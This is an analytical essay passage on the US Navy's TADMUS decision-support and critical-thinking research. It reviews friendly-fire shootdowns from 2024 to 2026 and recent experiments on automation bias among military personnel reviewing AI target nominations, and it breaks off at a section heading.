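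The designers also had a theoretical reason. Many earlier decision aids were based on methods for finding the best option, in which a person lists the options, weights the criteria and scores each option on each criterion. Hutchins and colleagues argue in their paper on design principles that experienced people under time pressure do not work this way and would not have time to. Their central hypothesis was that officers would make fewer errors with displays that matched the strategies experts already use.

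A weakness of this hypothesis is that if experts rely on recognition, a display that makes recognition easier may also help them recognize the wrong pattern faster. The basis-for-assessment panel was supposed to protect against this, but an officer who already feels sure may not read it.

The system also automated more judgments than the principle suggests. It labeled each contact as a threat or non-threat, ranked contacts by urgency and prompted officers to act. Hutchins and colleagues acknowledged that the response manager was partly a command display, and hoped officers would treat it as an assistant, not a checklist. After using the system, officers asked for a way to override its priorities and threat assessments.

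Those requests suggest that officers sometimes disagreed with the software, so its errors matter. An officer who sees the label "threat" first may read the evidence as an explanation of that label, even though the panel also lists the case against it. Morrison and colleagues do not report testing for this by making the system's assessment wrong in some scenarios and counting how often officers noticed.

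### The eight-team experiment

Morrison and colleagues tested the first version with eight expert teams in the DEFTT simulator. The teams first trained on the prototype and the usual displays and completed two practice scenarios. Each team then worked through four scenarios, two with the prototype beside the usual displays and two with the usual displays alone. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios and conditions, so practice was unlikely to favor either condition.

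The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many contacts, little time and many aircraft whose intent was unclear. At set times, the researchers asked the captain and tactical action officer which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Other experts judged whether the teams had taken the actions that the rules of engagement required.

| Measure | Result with the prototype |
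|---|---|
| Critical contacts named early and midway through a scenario | More (p < .05 at both points) |
| Critical contacts named late in a scenario | About the same |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | More likely (p < .05) |
| Warnings and radar illuminations | No difference |
| Spoken messages exchanging sensor data | Fewer per minute (p < .05) |
| Share of messages concerning critical contacts | Slightly higher, but not significant |

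The early advantage is useful even though it later disappeared. A dangerous contact may be obvious on any display by the end of a scenario, but an officer who notices it sooner has more ways to respond. He can send an aircraft to look at it, change course or issue a warning, then see what the contact does.

It is less clear that the officers understood the situation better. The prototype ranked contacts by priority, so a team could have scored well by reading out the top of the list. Experienced officers had helped to design the prototype. The experts who set the standard were a separate group, but they may have used much the same rules to decide which contacts mattered.

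The most common baseline error was failing to act when a contact came close enough to attack, so the result for defensive actions suggests that the prototype could help a crew in the Stark's position. However, the measure may have been unreliable. The experts used a modified version of a scoring index for air-defense teams, and Johnston and colleagues wrote in 1999 that getting raters to agree on such scores had been a major challenge.

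The researchers had predicted that officers with a better picture of the situation would warn and illuminate contacts later, because these actions can provoke a pilot. When they found no difference, several of the experts argued that these actions were a poor measure, since a commander might reasonably decide not to warn an aircraft he thought harmless. That is a fair point about coastal operations, but if either more or fewer warnings could reflect good judgment, the measure can't be evidence for or against the prototype.

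#### Quieter teams

Teams using the prototype exchanged less sensor data by voice, apparently because officers could read it themselves. In one case, a captain heard his tactical action officer order a warning, looked at the track history and immediately saw why. Fewer spoken reports could have helped aboard Vincennes, where the captain's adviser relied on repeated calls that the aircraft was descending.

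Talking less may also have a drawback, because the crew has fewer chances to hear that somebody disagrees. Two officers who look at the same display and say nothing may both accept the same mistake. The researchers recorded how often people spoke and what kind of message they sent, but did not report whether team members expressed doubts more or less often.

The evidence for quieter teams is also fairly weak. The test statistic for sensor-data messages was t(15) = 2.16, just above the 2.13 needed for significance. Fifteen degrees of freedom imply 16 independent pairs of observations, but only eight teams took part. A team's results in two scenarios are likely to be similar, so the data probably provide less evidence than 16 independent pairs would.

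The abstract claims more than the results show. It states that teams with the prototype made significantly fewer communications to clarify the situation, and suggests that they had greater confidence and a lower workload. In the detailed results, the overall proportion of clarifying messages did not differ. Messages clarifying speed, altitude and electronic signals became less common relative to other clarifications, while those about ambiguous orders became somewhat more common. The results give no figures for confidence or workload.

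#### Whether the panel prevents mistaken engagements

The researchers lacked the resources to test the modules separately, so the experiment cannot show whether the basis-for-assessment panel contributed to any of the improvements. Observers checked once a minute, and officers were looking at the prototype in 66% of the observations. They mostly used its upper half, which held the track summary, track profile and response manager. The improvements could have come entirely from those modules, and a simple graph of altitude might have produced much of the benefit.

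Morrison and colleagues nevertheless state that the panel reduces the likelihood of mistakenly engaging friendly or neutral aircraft, citing officers' high ratings of it for this purpose. The officers had long experience and had just used the panel in difficult scenarios, so their opinion has some value. But an officer who has committed to a wrong assessment does not know it is wrong, so he is poorly placed to judge whether the panel would have corrected him.

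The experiment was also too small to detect such an effect directly. The baseline experiment found two improper engagements in 24 scenario runs. At that rate, the 16 runs without the prototype would have included about 1.3. Even if the panel prevented every such mistake, the researchers could not have distinguished its effect from chance. A better experiment would use many scenarios in which the first evidence suggests an attack and later evidence points to a harmless aircraft, and would compare officers who have the whole system with officers who have everything except the panel.

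Ratings were also a poor guide to how well people could operate the system. Officers in the experiment gave the first version 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for ease of use. In *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Schmorrow (1998) gave people specific tasks to do with DSS-2, and they completed fewer than his target of 90%. Their ease-of-use ratings also fell below his target of "somewhat easy", yet all of them said they enjoyed working with the system. He did not test how well they made decisions with it.

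### Displays and training together

The program's last experiment combined the displays with training for complete six-person teams. Johnston and colleagues described the plan in 1999, when four teams had finished. The participants were experienced students at the Surface Warfare Officers School, each with at least 48 hours of practice in DEFTT.

| | Control teams | Teams with displays and training |
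|---|---|---|
| Planned number | 8 | 8 |
| Time | One day | Two days |
| Displays | Standard DEFTT displays | The prototype for the captain and tactical action officer, and standard displays for the other four members |
| Preparation | Practice at their posts and two training scenarios | A 45-minute tutorial on the prototype, instruction in decision making and teamwork, and the same two training scenarios with structured reviews |
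| Test | Four 30-minute scenarios set in the Persian Gulf | The same four scenarios |

The displays also became part of the training. After a practice scenario, the instructor could replay it on the prototype, pause at a difficult moment and ask the team what it should have done. One difficulty came from the rules of engagement, which required a crew to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own territorial airspace before warning it. In the narrow waters of the Persian Gulf, an aircraft could be close enough to launch a weapon before it left that airspace. During the replay, teams could discuss how to handle this conflict without the time pressure of an approaching aircraft.

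The replay also showed the other four members what the captain and tactical action officer could see, so they could learn which information they still needed to pass on. This might have reduced the risk that a better display for two people would leave the rest of the team out of the discussion.

Johnston and colleagues expected the trained teams to make faster and more accurate decisions, set better priorities, work together more effectively and feel less burdened, and they planned to score each of these. They would also use a camera to record where on the display the tactical action officer looked, and estimate his mental effort from changes in his pupils. The recordings could have shown whether officers consulted the basis-for-assessment panel at critical moments, which the eight-team experiment had measured only roughly.

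The planners also tried to improve the scoring. Raters would judge separately whether a team had planned an action and whether it had carried it out, because team members often discussed an action well before anyone reported doing it. The raters agreed on criteria beforehand and had a notebook of rules to consult.

Even a large difference between the two groups would leave the cause unclear, because one group had the displays, more instruction, structured reviews and a second day, and the other had none of these. Separating the effects would have required a group with training but no prototype and another with the prototype but no training. Five teams had used the prototype without the training in 1998, but the researchers were still refining their procedures at the time. The planned comparison could therefore test whether the whole package worked, but not whether officers trained in critical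 thinking used the panel better than untrained ones.

C. A. P. Smith, one of the planners, wrote a 2004 article with Johnston and Carol Paris on decision support for detecting deceptive threats. Deception is especially hard for these displays to handle because an attacker who flew like an airliner and sent a civilian IFF code would fill the panel with evidence that he was harmless.

### A score for performance and workload

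Three of the same researchers helped write *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Develop a Measure* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2013), which introduced a measure called team cognitive efficiency. The researchers applied it after an intervention that combined training with a decision support system, so the data very probably came from the experiment planned in 1999.

The score compares how well a team performs with how hard its members feel they are working. Fiore, Warta and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a Theoretical Framework of Task Complexity for Research on Visualization*, give the formula for cognitive efficiency as

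CE = (z_p − z_w) / √2

where z_p is performance and z_w is workload, each measured in standard deviations above or below the average. A positive score means that performance was high relative to workload. Participants rate their own workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire about mental effort, time pressure and similar demands.

Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, summarize the 2013 result. Teams with decision support had positive scores, control teams had negative ones, and some roles benefited more than others. If the researchers standardized the scores across two groups of equal size, the overall average had to be zero, and one group could be above it only if the other was below. The positive and negative scores would then be a single finding, that teams with decision support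 scored higher than control teams.

Both later papers attribute the result to decision support or graphical displays and do not mention the training. But if the teams followed the 1999 plan, the same teams had both the displays and the training, so the result is evidence only for the combination.

The score has a more basic limitation, because different kinds of team can receive the same one:

- A team that performs one standard deviation above average with a workload half a standard deviation above average scores (1 − 0.5)/√2 = 0.35.
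- A team with average performance and a workload half a standard deviation below average scores (0 + 0.5)/√2 = 0.35.
- A team that performs half a standard deviation below average with a workload one standard deviation below average scores (−0.5 + 1)/√2 = 0.35.

The last team performs worse than average but gets a positive score because its members find the work easy. An officer who settles on one explanation early may well feel less burdened than one who keeps checking, so premature commitment could raise the workload half of his score while making his decisions worse. Researchers who use the measure should therefore also report performance and workload separately.

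#### An autonomous aid for soldiers

Mullins and Fiore applied the measure to a more active system. They studied 28 US Army soldiers in two teams of 14, and each team completed ten simulated combat missions over five days. Each team had two squads of seven. Each squad had a commander, three drivers and three gunners, and controlled one crewed vehicle and two robotic ones.

In half the missions, the soldiers had an autonomous aid that alerted them when it might be useful to switch tasks or carry out a prepared maneuver. They could then use a tasking tool to reassign the work. For example, a soldier driving a robotic vehicle could switch to watching the surroundings of another vehicle. Unlike the TADMUS prototype, which mainly helped two officers judge contacts, this aid helped a team divide its work.

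Efficiency scores were higher in missions with the aid (β = 0.54, p < .001). The team whose members knew one another less well improved from −0.70 to 0.00, and the other team from −0.27 to −0.07. Mullins and Fiore suggest that the aid made up for a lack of familiarity, but with only two teams, any other difference between them could explain the result equally well.

They also conclude that the aid improved team performance, measured by how long a team took to complete a mission, by more than it added to individual workload. But they report only a combined score for performance and workload, so the soldiers might have finished no faster and just found the missions easier. All 14 members of a team shared the same completion time, so the 28 soldiers provided only 20 separate measurements of performance. Speed is also a poor measure of judgment about targets, since a team can finish sooner by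 checking less.

Software analysis of the soldiers' speech found more words associated with insight, as in "I don't think that's a good idea here", and a more positive tone in missions with the aid. The increase in insight words could mean that the soldiers were questioning the plan more often, but a word count cannot show whether their doubts were sensible or whether anyone acted on them.

Drivers and gunners gained about equally from the aid, but commanders gained much less. This difference is uncertain because there were only four commanders. Mullins and Fiore think commanders gained less because they still had to evaluate the aid's suggestions before passing them on.

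## What reached the fleet and what later shootdowns show

Army researchers were still adapting the TADMUS program's team debriefing methods in the 2010s, but none of the program's main papers shows that the Navy routinely used its critical-thinking course. In December 2024, the crew of another Aegis cruiser shot down a US Navy jet after making assumptions of the kind the course taught officers to look for.

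### What the services took up

By the late 1990s, the Navy had less money, smaller crews and more operations overseas, and it wanted training that sailors could do aboard ship. To meet that need, McCarthy and colleagues were designing the TADMUS Integrated Trainer, a self-paced computer course with separate modules on stress, teamwork and decision making. Students would watch explanations, experiment in a simulated situation, practice with immediate feedback, write notes and take a test. In one stress lesson, they would choose world events and their teammates' behavior, try different ways of coping, and record how each affected their performance.

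The decision module was meant to let students practice checking their own thinking when information is incomplete. It could have brought some of the critical-thinking course to many more officers than Cohen and colleagues reached in their experiments. But McCarthy and colleagues described the module while it was still in development, so their account is not evidence that ships received it.

The format also suited some lessons better than others. The trainer's tests reported the percentage of correct answers and explained why each other option was wrong, which is hard to do when a contact is ambiguous. A computer of the time could not easily have replaced the instructor in the crystal ball exercise, because the instructor has to respond to whatever the trainees suggest. McCarthy and colleagues expected instructors to remain important, mainly for leading the discussions after team exercises.

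Cohen and colleagues taught the critical-thinking course at two Navy schools as an experiment. A school could have adopted it later with little published evidence, because researchers seldom write papers about ordinary classes. The Army's teaching is somewhat better documented. Fallesen and colleagues described a course that the Army's staff college actually taught in the 1990s, though it is unclear for how long. The Army based its later web course on a different theory.

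The research on the displays describes prototypes in laboratories and schools. The displays' most visible legacy is the team efficiency score, which is evidence that they influenced how researchers measure teams, but not that any ship carried them.

#### Debriefings for infantry squads

Team Dimensional Training, a Navy method that grew out of the program's work on team self-correction, spread further. After an exercise, team members review how clearly they communicated and how well they exchanged information, supported one another and took the initiative. Joan Johnston, one of the TADMUS researchers, later helped bring the method to the Army. *A Team Training Field Research Study* (Johnston, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) describes a version adapted for infantry squads that have to treat casualties while under attack.

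In a standard Army review, the platoon leader spent about 40 minutes reviewing tactical events with the squad. The new version cut this to 20 minutes. Specialists then asked the soldiers what had led to good or poor teamwork, what had resulted from it, and what they should do differently. The trainer also had to keep the squad leader from doing most of the talking, which could make it easier for a junior soldier to mention something the leader had missed.

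Johnston and colleagues tested the training with 72 soldiers in eight squads. Four squads spent three and a half days in classes, virtual exercises and live exercises in a mock village. The other four had one day of live exercises with standard reviews. The researchers report that the full training improved learning, teamwork and performance. But they could not assign the squads at random, and the fully trained squads had far more practice, so the debriefings may have contributed only part of the benefit.

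The squad course also taught soldiers to spot anomalies that might require action, such as signs that a person is lying or under stress. This is closer to recognizing a threat than to doubting one already identified. The Army study is therefore good evidence that the Navy's debriefing method spread, but little evidence about training against premature commitment.

### What an inquiry can establish

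Official inquiries into later shootdowns can show whether the errors that TADMUS researchers studied still occur. But investigators already know that the aircraft was friendly, so the facts that pointed that way stand out to them. The crew received the same facts mixed with many others. Hindsight also makes it easy to think of a question that would have saved the aircraft.

A larger problem is that nobody investigates when a crew shoots down a real missile, or when it holds its fire and a friendly jet lands safely. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes an investigation chart showing that Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times in the Red Sea fighting by December 2024. One shootdown in that period does not give an error rate, because the number of friendly aircraft that crews tracked and correctly left alone is missing. An inquiry into one failure also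 can't show whether successful crews questioned their assessments more often. To find out, the Navy would have to review recordings of ordinary watches and correct engagements as well.

Luck also affects which mistakes become famous. Business Insider reported that in February 2024 a German warship fired at a US Reaper drone by mistake, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned. The malfunction did not make the decision to fire any better.

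### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In December 2024, USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as Vincennes, was in charge of air defense for the group of ships sailing with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen on 21 December, and the Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected. The group then spent several hours defending itself against drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*.

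Early on 22 December in the Red Sea, at about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time the day before, Gettysburg fired a missile at an F/A-18 that was approaching the carrier to land. The two aviators saw the launch and thought the target was a drone. When the missile turned toward them, they ejected, and both survived. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

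The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its 152-page investigation a year later, and reporters have quoted much of the unredacted text. The crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Seck reports that people aboard believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

#### The evidence against a missile attack

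Investigators found that the crew should have recognized from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025). Public accounts identify only some of this evidence. The carrier was operating aircraft at the time, and the jets were returning to it. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where others had reported a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

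Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, also knew that the flight plan had changed. After the early Houthi response, commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. Hodges told investigators that this surprised him, and he had called his superiors to raise his concern. He therefore had reason to expect jets where the original plan had not put them, but his concern does not seem to have affected how the crew judged the contacts.

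Equipment problems made all of this harder. The ship's IFF system had failed intermittently during the deployment, and Link 16, the data network through which US ships and aircraft share positions and identities, had been down for about three hours that evening. The fullest press account, TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, adds that the crew had kept the ship's radar coverage reduced until shortly before the shooting so that a helicopter could land. An airborne early-warning plane overhead was also having radar problems.

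The officers and sailors on watch did not know about the IFF fault. The Washington Times reports that the watch had changed while the jets were flying back, and the new team had not heard that the system was malfunctioning. This changed how much the missing identification should have counted. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an officer first gives a contact a 10% chance of being a missile, or odds of 1 to 9, and that a missile never appears as friendly. If working equipment fails to identify a friendly jet only 2% of the time, the missing identification is 50 times as likely with a missile as with a jet:

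1/9 × 50 = 50/9, or about an 85% chance of a missile

If faulty equipment fails to identify half of all friendly jets, it is only twice as likely:

1/9 × 2 = 2/9, or about an 18% chance of a missile

The same blank on the screen can therefore be strong or very weak evidence. An officer who thought the system was working could have reasoned well from what he knew and still reached the wrong conclusion.

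#### How much time there was

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes investigators' conclusion that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". But public accounts do not give the length of time the crew had tracked the first jet before firing, which is the most important missing number for judging whether critical thinking could have helped. A cruise missile flying at 540 knots covers 9 nautical miles a minute, so a crew that first saw one at 18 miles would have two minutes at most. A quick call to the carrier might fit, but a crystal ball exercise of the length used in class would not.

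The investigation's best-known interval is the almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, when the battle watch captain did not order anyone to stop shooting. An order then would have come too late to save the first jet, because the first missile was already in flight or about to launch. The second missile followed within about a minute. Investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, and he may have had enough time if he knew immediately what was happening. But public accounts do not establish whether the call to stop shooting came before the second launch, so it is hard to tell how realistic the investigators' judgment is.

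#### What the investigators blamed

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also said people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three broader causes: too little training together, poor cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. Forceful backup means that people who see a mistake speak up and keep pressing until someone deals with it.

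The two ships had had little chance to learn to work together. Gettysburg had rejoined the strike group three days before the shootdown and had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. It took no part in planning the strikes, and the air wing's plan for air defense that night did not reach every unit. A strike group official told investigators that their joint exercise had lasted only two days, which left no time to try a different approach when something did not work.

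*Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators also faulted the crew for missing warning signs and trusting the ship's technology too much. Business Insider reports that fatigue may have contributed and that there was some confusion over whether the Houthi attack had ended.

These findings only partly fit premature commitment. Investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, the kind of hidden assumption the critical-thinking course was designed to expose. But, as in the Vincennes case, much of the contrary evidence was spread among several people, this time on different ships. Hodges's team was unable to help him understand the situation. Better reasoning by the captain might have helped little without better information from the people around him.

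The people on watch failed to use forceful backup even though the Navy had trained and certified them in it. Sailors may know how to challenge a mistake in an exercise and still not recognize when to do it during an attack, and a critical-thinking course would face the same difficulty.

#### Which questions could have helped

The table applies the STEP cycle to the assumptions behind Gettysburg's decision to fire.

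| Assumption | Actual situation | Useful question | When someone could have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All friendly aircraft have landed. | At least three jets were still in the air. | Which aircraft is the carrier still waiting for? | Before firing, by calling the carrier |
| IFF and Link 16 are working. | Both had failed repeatedly. | If this were one of our jets, how would it look on our screens? | At the change of watch |
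| The first target was a missile. | Someone on a voice circuit was asking the ship to stop shooting. | Could that call be about the contact we just fired at? | Possibly before the second shot |

The question about the screens is the most promising, because someone could have asked it when no contact was approaching. Knowing about the fault would have given the new watch team a reason not to treat "unknown" as a sign of danger. They could also have agreed on another way to check a contact, such as keeping with the carrier a count of returning jets. This would extend STEP's planning step to the equipment that supplies the evidence.

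Asking the carrier about missing aircraft could have corrected the error directly, but only if somebody there had an accurate count and answered in time. The question about the radio call would have come too late for the first jet but might have spared the second jet's crew a near miss. In a real attack, each check would also take time the ship's crew needed for defense, so they would need to agree in advance when to fire without an answer.

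The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system. Officials told TWZ that the IFF problem had affected other ships too, and mentioned 15 new training initiatives. Repairs address a missing identification more directly than training does, but they do not help a crew that faces a new fault. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's combined risk from poor equipment and limited proficiency, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude". His comments, quoted by Seck, attribute part of the failure to question to command levels well above the combat information center.

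### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait at the start of March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six aviators ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses during active combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It says the cause was under investigation.

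Press reports soon suggested that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired on the jets shortly after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) points out that both aircraft types carry IFF equipment, so the main unanswered question is why the pilot did not identify the F-15Es before firing. CENTCOM declined to comment.

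If those reports are right, a useful STEP question for the pilot would have been, "What should I see if this aircraft is American?" He could have looked for an IFF reply, asked a ground controller about allied flights, or perhaps flown close enough to recognize an F-15E. The shootdown took place shortly after 7 a.m. in Kuwait, so he would have had daylight. But the public record does not show how far away he was, what his instruments displayed, what controllers had told him or how long he had to decide. Nor does it show how much time passed between the first loss and the third, so we can't tell whether anyone had time to reconsider after the first.

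A pilot alone in a fighter also has nobody beside him to play the crystal ball and ask how his assessment could be wrong, so a ground controller might have to ask him.

On 4 December 2026, a US aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected safely. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Iranian forces had just launched several drones and missiles toward American forces and commercial ships. Two days later, Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting", a term the Pentagon now uses in place of "friendly fire". Asking whether any American aircraft were nearby might have helped, but it is unclear whether anyone had time to ask, because investigators were still establishing what the crew or pilot who fired knew, and when.

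## Checking targets nominated by machines

Officers in the TADMUS experiments used an aircraft's movements and their crews' reports to form their own explanation of what it was doing. When software proposes a target, the human reviewer starts with a ready-made explanation. The software may have searched more intelligence data than anyone could read, and the reviewer may see only its conclusion and a confidence score.

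A machine target nomination is a person, object or place that software proposes as a target for human approval. The usual worry about the human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other evidence. Reviewers may act on a wrong output, or miss something because the machine gave no alert. They can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgment.

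Automation bias and premature commitment can both lead a person to ignore contrary evidence, but they may need different remedies. A naval officer who retraced his own reasoning could find the point where he had guessed, but a reviewer can retrace the software's reasoning only if he can see the evidence behind it. If a nomination reads "weapons store, 85%", a reviewer who has the images and their dates can ask what else would explain them. With only the label and the number, he can still imagine ways the nomination could be wrong, but he can't tell which of them the evidence rules out.

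The Vincennes shootdown is a poor guide to checking a machine's nominations. According to the official inquiry, the Aegis system tracked Flight 655 accurately and the crew misidentified it. The crew failed to use accurate measurements, whereas a reviewer of nominations has to judge a machine's conclusion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) does use the shootdown as a guide, but it presents the event as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected that output.

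### The developers' extensions of 1997

By 1997, the developers of the critical-thinking course had begun adapting it to decision aids. Cohen and colleagues mention two projects in their 1998 chapter. In one, Cohen, Parasuraman, Serfaty and Andes worked on training for the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a program on decision aids for helicopter pilots. The training covered ways to monitor how reliable the aid's conclusions were. Pilots would also use the aid differently depending on how much they trusted it, the stakes and the time available.

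This is close to the quick test, except that it depends on trust in the aid instead of familiarity with the situation. It has a similar weakness, because a pilot who trusts a usually accurate aid will seldom check it and so may miss its rare mistakes. He also needs to know how the aid performs in the conditions he is facing, not just how far to trust it in general, because software might recognize tanks well in open desert and badly in a town.

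The other project used the recognition/metacognition model to design decision aids for automatic target recognition, in which software finds and labels military objects in sensor data. This is the closest the developers' work comes to machine target nomination.

Cohen and colleagues report no test results for either project. They call their work in these and other fields "successful application" and take it as a sign that the training can transfer. But adapting a course to a new job shows only that someone could write suitable lessons. To find out whether the lessons helped, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained people using the same aid. The chapter lists the design of decision aids and the combination of training with decision support as subjects for future research.

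### Three experiments with military participants

Recent experiments complicate the common claim that soldiers simply approve whatever a machine proposes. Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Shereshevsky, with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, studied Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), research he also describes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). In Australia, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested trainee officers (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*).

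| | Kahn and colleagues | *Black Box Warfare* | Dobos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 cadets, compared with 702 young civilians from nine countries | 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments | 81 Australian trainee officers |
| Decision | Is this aircraft ours or the enemy's? | Should this strike go ahead? | Should I shoot the person in this video? |
| Machine's contribution | Advice after the participant's first answer | Recommendations from a replica of a real targeting system | Labels on objects in the video |
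| Comparison | The same advice from a human analyst | Information from human intelligence officers | Video without labels |
| Main result | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians | Participants approved fewer strikes when the information came from the AI | Labels made no significant difference |

#### The West Point cadets

Each cadet identified ten aircraft by the shape of their wings and tails, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After answering, the cadet usually received a recommendation and could change the answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation was right, whether it came from an AI or a person, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

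On the easier tasks, participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves. When that advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

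Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, so the civilians had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores makes the gap in skill a less likely explanation, but cadets differ from other young people in many ways besides their training. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

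The researchers counted algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. These figures are hard to interpret because they include every failure to switch after correct advice. The number of trials suggests that this includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

The cadets were influenced more by how well tested they believed the adviser was than by whether it was a human or an AI. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when they believed testing was still going on. The rates were 6.5% for AI advisers and 6.1% for human ones. Elsewhere the paper gives the cadets' overall rate of switching as 14%, which is higher than all four of these figures, so the ratio between the first two is probably more reliable than the figures themselves.

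It makes sense to put more trust in an adviser described as well tested, but only if the description is true. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva, argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it. If so, a reviewer who has learned to rely on test results would need to know which tests were done and under what conditions.

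#### The Israeli personnel

Participants in the Israeli research were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

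The sample is large and military, and the researchers copied a real system's interface. But comparing approval rates does not show how well people detect mistakes. Participants could have trusted the AI less than the human officers and still approved too many bad nominations from both. To measure how well people detect mistakes, researchers would have to include nominations they knew to be wrong and count how many of those the participants approved.

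According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the added explanations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. That is an improvement if the nominations were sound, but if some were wrong, the explanations could have made people more willing to approve the bad ones.

#### The Australian trainees

Each Australian trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and controlled a simulated remote weapon. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one set of clips, an unknown person approached carrying either a rifle or a camera. Labels imitated the output of software that draws a box around an object and names it, and some of the names were wrong.

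Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues had warned them that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. The trainees could also see the person, whereas a reviewer may have no independent view of someone software picked from a database.

The trainees' decisions left room for improvement. If the researchers fitted an ordinary logistic model, their estimates for the clearer videos imply about a 93% chance of a correct decision when the person carried a rifle and 29% when the person carried a camera. The trainees therefore seem to have shot at many people holding cameras. Correct labels did not improve decisions on average, but the published models do not show whether the labels helped in the camera clips.

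These results don't rule out automation bias in a working targeting cell. The cadets judged ten aircraft and the Australians watched twelve clips, so neither group had weeks of experience with a system that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software could therefore make a reviewer less likely to notice its remaining mistakes.

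### Deciding before seeing the advice

One possible safeguard is to make the reviewer commit to a judgment before seeing the machine's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulation by chatbots, reviews the evidence and reports that forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in tasks with a single decision. But it also cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric judgments of the risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

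All the cadets in the West Point experiment answered before seeing the advice. Without a comparison group that saw the advice first, the experiment cannot show whether this order contributed to their low error rate.

People's confidence in their first answer may also affect whether they adopt the AI's. In an exploratory analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. Deciding first may therefore protect a confident reviewer more than a hesitant one. It could also make a confident reviewer cling to his own mistake, replacing automation bias with premature commitment.

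In targeting, a reviewer who sees a building on his screen already knows that software selected it, even if the label is hidden. One possible solution is to mix in buildings that the software did not select and ask him to judge each one from the images before he sees any label. This would test whether the evidence convinces a reviewer who does not know which buildings the software selected, but it would double the number of cases if half were decoys. It would also work badly when a nomination rests on patterns in more phone records than a person could examine.

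### Showing the evidence

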